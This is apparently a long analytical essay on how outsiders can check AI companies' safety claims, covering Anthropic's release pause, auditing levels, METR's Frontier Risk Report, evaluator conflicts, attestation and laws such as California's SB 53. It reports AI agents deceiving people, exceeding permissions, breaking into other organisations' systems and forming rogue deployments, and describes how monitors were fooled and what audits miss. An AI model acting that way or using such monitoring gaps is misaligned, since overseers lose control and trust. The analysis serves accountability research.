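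Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not treat it as a sacrifice. If the company was still worth the $1.75 trillion implied by its first day's closing price, the rise added about $120 billion to its value. This is poor evidence that caution raises a company's value, however, because investors may have been reacting to weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts doubted them. The best test of Amodei's beliefs is also how much he expected the announcement to cost, and he may have expected something quite different from what happened.

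He did avoid one possible cost, because he spoke eleven days after Anthropic had sold its shares, when bad news could no longer reduce the amount it raised.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause could become expensive, but it has not yet lasted long enough to cost much, and Anthropic can still sell its existing models and use the new ones itself. If the pause continues after a competitor releases a better model, Anthropic will start to lose customers, and its willingness to lose them will be much stronger evidence that it believes its warnings than the announcement was.

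### Why a six-week delay might gain two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much these measures would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only two to three days for the pretraining delay.

The number is small because Anthropic has postponed one training run while continuing its research. Its staff can still run experiments, improve their methods and train existing models further. They lose six weeks of help from a better model. As a simplified example, suppose the new model would have made research 6% faster. Going without it for 42 days would then set research back by 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days. When the run starts in January, the researchers will also use whatever they have learned in the meantime.

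The 14-day wait looks smaller but could matter more, because it applies again each time a better model arrives. Lifland estimates that keeping it up while AI takes over research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it uses the same model as Lifland, so it is not independent confirmation. Both estimates assume that the wait continues, whereas Anthropic has promised only a trial.

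All these figures are medians of widely varying outcomes, and the people who produced them have an interest in the result. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, and a group that wants such a long delay benefits if voluntary delays look trivial. But Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low and calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible", which suggests he isn't only trying to belittle Anthropic.

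The estimate is also a poor test of Anthropic's sincerity, because it measures how much the delay slows the danger, not how much Anthropic loses by it. A company could lose a fortune on a precaution that does nothing. In this case both effects are probably modest, because continued research will make the January model better than the November one would have been, so Anthropic will recover some of what it lost. Amodei wanted the six weeks mainly for work on security and alignment, so slowing the danger by only two or three days would be a poor result only if that work achieved little.

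Anthropic's measures are still much smaller than its warnings seem to call for. In his September essay, Amodei argued that the industry must slow down so that work on the risks can keep up, and hoped this might gain "an extra year or two". Everything Anthropic has done by itself so far has gained weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's model.

### People who resigned and people who signed

An individual's sacrifice can be easier to interpret than a company's, because one person made the decision and bore the loss. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human level. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that May that departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and said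 his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

After the reports, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares. Kokotajlo's decision is still evidence of what he believed, because he expected to lose his shares when he made it. It is hard to think of a selfish reason to risk that much money for the freedom to criticise a former employer. He has since become a well-known forecaster, but he could hardly have counted on that.

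Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is also good evidence of sincerity, though it is unclear how much money he gave up. He left about two months before the company's shares went on sale. If he had to forfeit a large holding, his sacrifice was similar to Kokotajlo's, but if he kept his shares, he may have become rich anyway. Either way, he left a job at one of the most sought-after employers in the industry. Nolan reports that he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of its market debut.

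Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't have to stop working, and an employer would find it awkward to punish them when more than a thousand people across the industry had signed. Within two months Amodei himself was calling for a slowdown. The letter is useful evidence that worry is widespread inside the companies, but signing it shows less conviction than resigning does.

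None of this shows that the danger is real. People have given up fortunes, and sometimes their lives, for beliefs that contradict one another, so some of them must have been wrong. Resignations are also a biased sample of opinion. If 1% of a company's 5,000 employees became convinced that its work might kill everyone, and half of them left, 25 people would resign in protest. Newspapers would be much more likely to interview them than the 4,950 who weren't convinced.

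The people who stay have salaries and shares that give them a reason not to believe the warnings, so their silence is not strong evidence of safety either. Some stay despite their fears. Evan Hubinger shares Coxon's fear and publicly supported him, but did not resign. His decision would make sense if he thought he could reduce the risk more from inside, or if he liked his job. The best reason to listen to any of these people is their knowledge of the models, but they can share only part of it with outsiders.

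### What unnamed insiders told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

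The story makes one claim about what employees believe and another about what the models are like. Reporters can check what employees believe by talking to enough of them. They can't test an unreleased model, so they depend on people who may have used it or may only have heard about it from colleagues.

"Many" is also vague. In a company of 5,000, 2% of the staff is 100 people, which a journalist could honestly call many. Employees who want a slowdown have more reason to contact a reporter than those who think everything is going well. Others may enjoy hinting at a secret model that is too powerful to sell, and some have shares that could rise if investors believe such a model exists. Because the sources are unnamed, readers can't weigh these motives as they can with Coxon or Kokotajlo, and a source who exaggerates won't be embarrassed later. But anonymity also lets people speak who would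 otherwise lose their jobs.

The companies' replies make the story more believable. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Neither reply, as Axios reported it, disputed that such models existed. Six days later, Anthropic announced its hold on general release, as one would expect if the story was broadly right. OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 because of its behaviour in tests. It is therefore likely that a substantial group of employees hold this view and that their concerns have influenced decisions. We don't know how dangerous the models are or how far ahead they are of the public ones.

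Some employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The July incidents support this, because the models that broke into other organisations' computers did so during the companies' own tests. Withholding a model keeps it away from criminals, but a company that still runs it every day has not removed the danger that it will escape control.

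### The argument against stopping alone

Despite the pauses, both companies are still trying to build and sell stronger models. Within about two months, OpenAI had replaced the model it shelved. Anthropic has raised a record sum from investors and is still spending heavily on equipment. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. Some argue that the company has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

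Anthropic says it keeps developing AI because, if it alone stopped, someone worse would take the lead. In his November essay, Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants Anthropic to lead so that it can influence its competitors, but concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the field.

A LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, put rough numbers on this reasoning. In the example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, and 60% if a competitor does. If Anthropic has a 40% chance of being first, staying in the race gives an overall chance of 68% (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6), compared with 60% if it leaves. Someone who believed these numbers could be terrified of AI and still choose to build it, so continuing to build doesn't prove that the warnings are insincere.

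But the calculation leaves out how Anthropic affects its competitors. If they would slow down without it, raising their chance of a good outcome from 60% to 70%, Anthropic should leave. Nobody knows whether they would, and history is not encouraging. The founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, feared a reckless race, and both groups added a competitor to it.

The reasoning also has no natural limit. By the same logic, a company that thought its own model had an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe should keep building it if it thought a competitor's had a 90% chance. Every company can tell itself that it is the careful one, and at least some of them must be wrong. Amodei does set a kind of limit. His company believes AI can be built safely, and he writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind, and the people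 judging that evidence would have a financial reason to continue, because they would be running a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

The argument also justifies refusing to stop for good much better than it justifies refusing to slow down further. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that, so a company worried only about China could have delayed longer. OpenAI is the closer threat to Anthropic's lead, and it is a commercial competitor as well as a possible danger.

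Lifland, who wants far more than Anthropic has offered, agrees that one company or country can't solve the problem alone. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China would allow without an agreement between the two. He would pause research now to show that America was serious, try hard to negotiate, and resume as slowly as possible if China raced ahead anyway. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

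A company that keeps developing AI only because its competitors do should want binding rules that would slow them all down. Anthropic's lobbying partly fits this. OpenAI's resistance to binding laws makes it harder to believe that competition is its only reason for continuing.

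## Who can check a company's claims, and what happens if they are false?

When OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had paused some of their work, most people had no way to check the explanations. A few organisations test unreleased models or read internal records, and a few laws punish false statements. But these checks and laws both have gaps that a company could use to mislead people at little risk.

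### What each kind of check can miss

Anyone who reads a system card carefully can spot contradictions, missing comparisons and vague descriptions of methods, as Reed and colleagues did with the STREAM checklist. But readers can't tell whether the numbers are right, and a company can hide a bad result by leaving it out.

Testing the public product is better because the outsider produces the result. But outsiders cannot test unreleased models or versions without safeguards, and they may not know which system they tested. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that a name like GPT-4o refers to a service whose parts the company can change at any time, including the model, its hidden instructions, its filters and the hardware. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The name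 never changed, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

OpenAI attaches a code to its answers that should help users notice when the system has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis made 69,600 observations of this code over two months, covering six model names. The code varied too much to identify the system behind any of the six, even the versions with a fixed date. Some of the changes may have been harmless, such as a move to different hardware. But a company whose product fails an outside test can say it has since changed the system, and the tester can't prove otherwise.

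Outsiders need the company's cooperation to learn more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Access and duration | What it can catch | What a company could still hide | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Several versions of one model, with filters on or off; weeks to a few months | Dangerous skills that appear in standard tests | Skills that take expertise to bring out, other models, and anything it deliberately conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
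| 2 (moderate) | Some model internals, samples of logs, internal documents and staff interviews; months | Cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems in records the auditors did not sample, and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | All models, training data and internal messages about safety; several years | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment or involves several organisations | Several million dollars a year |
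| 4 (very high) | The same, plus hardware checks, surprise visits and several independent teams; continuous | Even fairly small secret training runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet | Several million dollars a year |

Level 1 was the highest level anyone in the industry had reached when Brundage and colleagues published their paper in January 2026. It roughly corresponds to a thorough test before release. Auditors at this level largely take the company's statements at face value, so they may find honest mistakes but probably not fraud.

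At Level 2, auditors also see internal records, but only a sample of them. Suppose they read a random 5% of a company's logs. If a cover-up left traces in three logs, the auditors have a 14% chance of reading at least one of them (1 − 0.95³). If it left traces in 20, the chance is 64%. If the company chooses which logs to hand over, it can reduce the chance to zero.

Most people would call the top two levels a full audit, but neither was feasible yet in January. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Under level 4, which borrows from arms control, inspectors would take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power.

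Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes this kind of auditing, and several co-authors work for organisations that would get more business if it became common. These interests are a reason to be careful with their claim that the industry needs more audits, but they give little reason to doubt the description of what level 1 misses, because that description reflects poorly on work some of the co-authors already do.

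### Inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 shows what outsiders can learn with unusually good access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the risk report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks to date, but METR wrote that document for its supporters.

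The Frontier Risk Report examines whether AI agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

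METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power.

To assess opportunity, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The result overstates the monitors' weakness, because they can read a model's written reasoning but could not read the researcher's notes. METR thinks that with access to those notes, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

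METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The July attack on Hugging Face fits this fairly well. OpenAI had started the agents itself, but its staff did not know about the break-in until they investigated, and they then found evidence of it within about a day. The qualification "active investigation" was important because the agents had finished the attack before OpenAI began looking.

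METR still relied on the companies for much of its evidence. It partly based its confidence in monitoring on their statements that they had not deliberately trained models to make their reasoning look readable. If one of those statements was wrong, monitoring at that company is less reliable than METR thought. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report includes 44 incidents. Some came from the companies' own disclosures, so the count partly depends on how hard each company searched.

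METR also wrote a private report for each company, and backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* says the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report. A company could therefore keep an embarrassing fact from readers, but METR would still know it and could take it into account in its conclusions. No company had to take part, and some developers, such as xAI, are absent.

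In July METR said that to investigate a serious incident properly, investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, work that could take weeks or months. Soon afterwards it had six days on site at OpenAI for its own inquiry.

### Who pays the evaluators?

The British government funds the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose tests of Claude Mythos Preview provided some of the most useful public evidence about the model. AISI had no legal power to demand access to a model when the government created it in 2023, so it needed the companies' goodwill. The government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

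AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. It now answers to an administration that has quarrelled with Anthropic, which could influence its published findings about Anthropic's models. Both organizations give developers feedback privately, and much of their work never becomes public.

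METR relies on donations, including some from AISI, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies or their employees, but it gets free use of the companies' models ("significant free tokens"). METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how companies and evaluators negotiate over a text. For a 2025 report, Anthropic showed METR the full and redacted drafts, and METR commented publicly on the redactions. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. Few evaluators let readers see what changed between versions of a review, but in May 2026 METR published two versions of another review, with an appendix explaining the differences.

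Companies that give evaluators access also require secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and that they refer to it by a codename. Companies have some reason to insist on this. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026, though the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

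Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, charges companies the market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the organization refuses work if the pay depends on the result, and bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. It also turns down separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates. These rules make it hard for a company to buy a particular result, but Apollo still depends on repeat business.

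Epoch AI depends mostly on one donor. Its *Support us* page lists about $48 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving since 2022, roughly 95% of the large donations for which it gives a figure. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have also been clients, and Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. A smaller donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Outsiders can identify these conflicts because Epoch AI publishes them. An evaluator that published less would appear to have fewer conflicts even if it had just as many.

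### How evaluators become lenient

Free access can influence an evaluator much as payment can, as METR's investigators more or less conceded after their inquiry at OpenAI. METR could replace lost money with other donations, but only OpenAI can give it access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

Evaluators as a group can become more lenient even if no company threatens them and none of them softens a finding. Suppose half are strict and half are lenient, and after each round of tests companies invite back 60% of the strict ones and 90% of the lenient ones. After three rounds, 77% of the remaining evaluators will be lenient (0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.6³)).

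Staff also move between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. Barnes, who founded METR and used to work at OpenAI, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers who understand how those companies train their models. Researchers who might later apply for a job at a company have a reason not to offend it. But an evaluator that refused to hire anyone with industry experience would understand the models less well, so Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between the two.

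Evaluators can also be biased towards alarm. METR's donors give because they worry about AI, and they might give less if METR found that everything was fine. METR's fundraising success doesn't show that it exaggerates, and the Frontier Risk Report contains reassuring findings as well as frightening ones. The reassuring findings still deserve a little extra weight, because they don't help METR raise money.

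*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions that evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access, pay that depends on results, and when staff should step aside. Such rules can prevent bribery but do less to reduce evaluators' dependence on a company's goodwill. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. METR doesn't describe itself as an auditor. Companies that mention its tests in launch posts are unlikely to include its statement, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it never meant to claim that it provides "meaningful oversight or accountability".

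### Can a signed record prove which model took the test?

Cryptography could settle some disputes without anyone having to trust the evaluator or the company. For *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system that produces a signed record of a test. It uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into.

The company sends its encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave computes a hash of each, runs the test, and signs a record that links the two hashes to the score. It signs with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip. The company then publishes the record. When a customer sends the model a question, another enclave can check that the model's hash matches the one in the record.

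Comparing hashes would have exposed Meta's substitution at the launch of Llama 4, because the version people downloaded would have had a different hash from the one with the high score. It would also solve the problem Ristea and Mavroudis describe, as long as the hashes covered the filters and hidden instructions as well as the model.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the prototype with a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors. This cost 21.7 times as much as using a graphics chip and took about 100 times as long. They expect newer chips to bring the cost down to about five times that of a graphics chip. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only samples of a model's internal calculations. This cuts the time needed to prove which model produced an answer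 from minutes to milliseconds.

But a signature can't prove that the test was any good. The chip will sign a score whether the test had ten easy questions or a thousand hard ones. A company could also run twenty signed tests and publish only the best result, unless the system publicly records every test as it starts. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many important properties may remain impossible to verify under a treaty even if the security problems are solved, because the science of testing models is still young.

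Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which companies train their models to do well on benchmarks. Keeping the benchmark questions secret brought most scores closer to what customers experienced, but made a few less accurate. The simulation relied on many invented numbers, so they offer this as a hypothesis to test.

The technology also depends on nobody powerful attacking it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor or control AI models in use and judged none of them adequate against a government that ran a model and wanted to cheat.

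### California's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers large enough to face the act's heaviest duties also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

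The ban is narrow because "catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without human supervision, or a model evading control. The ban would not cover an inflated coding score, but it might cover a false containment claim if containment was part of how the company managed such a risk.

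The act exempts a false statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators added this exemption while the bill was under discussion and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state's attorney general can sue for up to that amount per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026, so the fine is probably a weaker deterrent than the prospect of a court case that exposes internal documents.

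Companies may black out parts of their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

A reader of the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to stop talking about catastrophic risk. This is a fair point about interviews and essays, which are voluntary. But large developers still have to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They also have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but those are confidential.

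The duty to report incidents has a large gap. A model that escapes control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is hurt. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer must report it only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

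California has begun to look at possible violations. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That month the attorney general, Rob Bonta, was adding AI expertise to his office, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In September he opened an investigation of the Hugging Face hack, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico story.

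### Europe's new powers

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The AI Act bases the percentage on the previous year's turnover, so the largest possible fine for Anthropic in 2026 would be about $138 million. Its revenue has grown so much that a fine in 2027 could exceed $1 billion.

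The Act lets the Commission fine a developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. It does not generally penalize exaggerated claims to the public. The Act helps with checking claims mainly because companies must answer the Commission's questions, whereas they can ignore a journalist's.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act. Ansari cites legal research that concludes nearly the opposite, that the Act covers models a company uses internally, with only narrow exceptions. The Commission may have to settle this question before it considers whether either company misled anyone.

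### What investors can sue over

American securities law covers a wider range of claims, because it applies to any important false statement a company makes in connection with selling its shares. Regulators have used it against companies that made exaggerated claims about their AI.

In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 after the SEC accused them of claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by saying its drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-takers. People had to step in on the vast majority of orders. That April prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines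 were doing it by hand.

These cases all concerned what a product was doing at the time, which investigators could check by counting orders or reading contracts. A claim that an unreleased model is close to automating research would be much harder to disprove in court. Judges also tend to dismiss vague praise, such as "our most capable model yet", as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on.

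Two Supreme Court decisions help determine when a company is liable for misleading investors without lying outright. In *Omnicare* (2015), the court held that a sincere opinion in a share prospectus can still mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. An AI company that wrote "we believe our models are well contained" in its prospectus while ignoring contrary test results could be liable. In *Macquarie* (2024), the court held that the main anti-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure silence. Publishing only flattering test results could break that rule if the omissions made those results misleading, but publishing none would not.

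Anthropic faces a stricter standard for the documents it used to sell its shares in November. Investors who sue over a false statement in those documents do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, but they must have lost money. Anyone who bought at $83 has no loss to recover while the price stays above that. The anti-fraud rules also apply when a private company such as OpenAI sells shares, as they did to Nate.

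### Checking a new claim

A reader without access or legal powers can still test a company's claim. They can find its exact wording, split it into parts, ask who had access, look for someone whose interests oppose the company's, and check the claim again later. A claim Google made in November 2026 is good practice.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a pilot test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a secure enclave. They call the pilot a world first and say the method offers "cryptographic guarantees that an evaluator's prompts are not shared with the model owner". They do not claim that the test proves the model is safe, and they do not report how it scored.

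The claim has at least four parts: the test took place, Google could not see the questions, the evaluators could not see Google's model, and the model was "frontier-class". The last part is doubtful, because Flash Lite was one of Google's small, cheap models in 2025, and by November 2026 Google had released several models in its Gemini 4 series.

AVERI and MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, took part in the main test, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran another with its own questions. With these outside witnesses, the test almost certainly happened. But Google owned the model and the cloud computers, its own service checked the enclave's signature, and it kept some of its code secret from the evaluators. An enclave protects its users if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against them, but here the cloud provider was Google, which was not supposed to see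 the questions. The "guarantee" is therefore good protection against an accidental leak but weaker protection against deliberate cheating by Google. Trask and colleagues disclose all these weaknesses, which makes the rest of their account more believable.

AVERI wanted to keep its questions secret from Google, so their interests conflicted on that point. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and still accepted the arrangement, which is some evidence that the risk was small. But AVERI also wants this kind of auditing to spread, and its staff helped write the paper. A security researcher who could become famous by breaking the enclave would be a better critic.

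The claim will deserve more confidence if a later test uses a verifier that Google does not run, code that outsiders can fully inspect, and one of Google's strongest models. Trask and colleagues say they will revisit the verifier and the code, so readers can check in a year whether they have.
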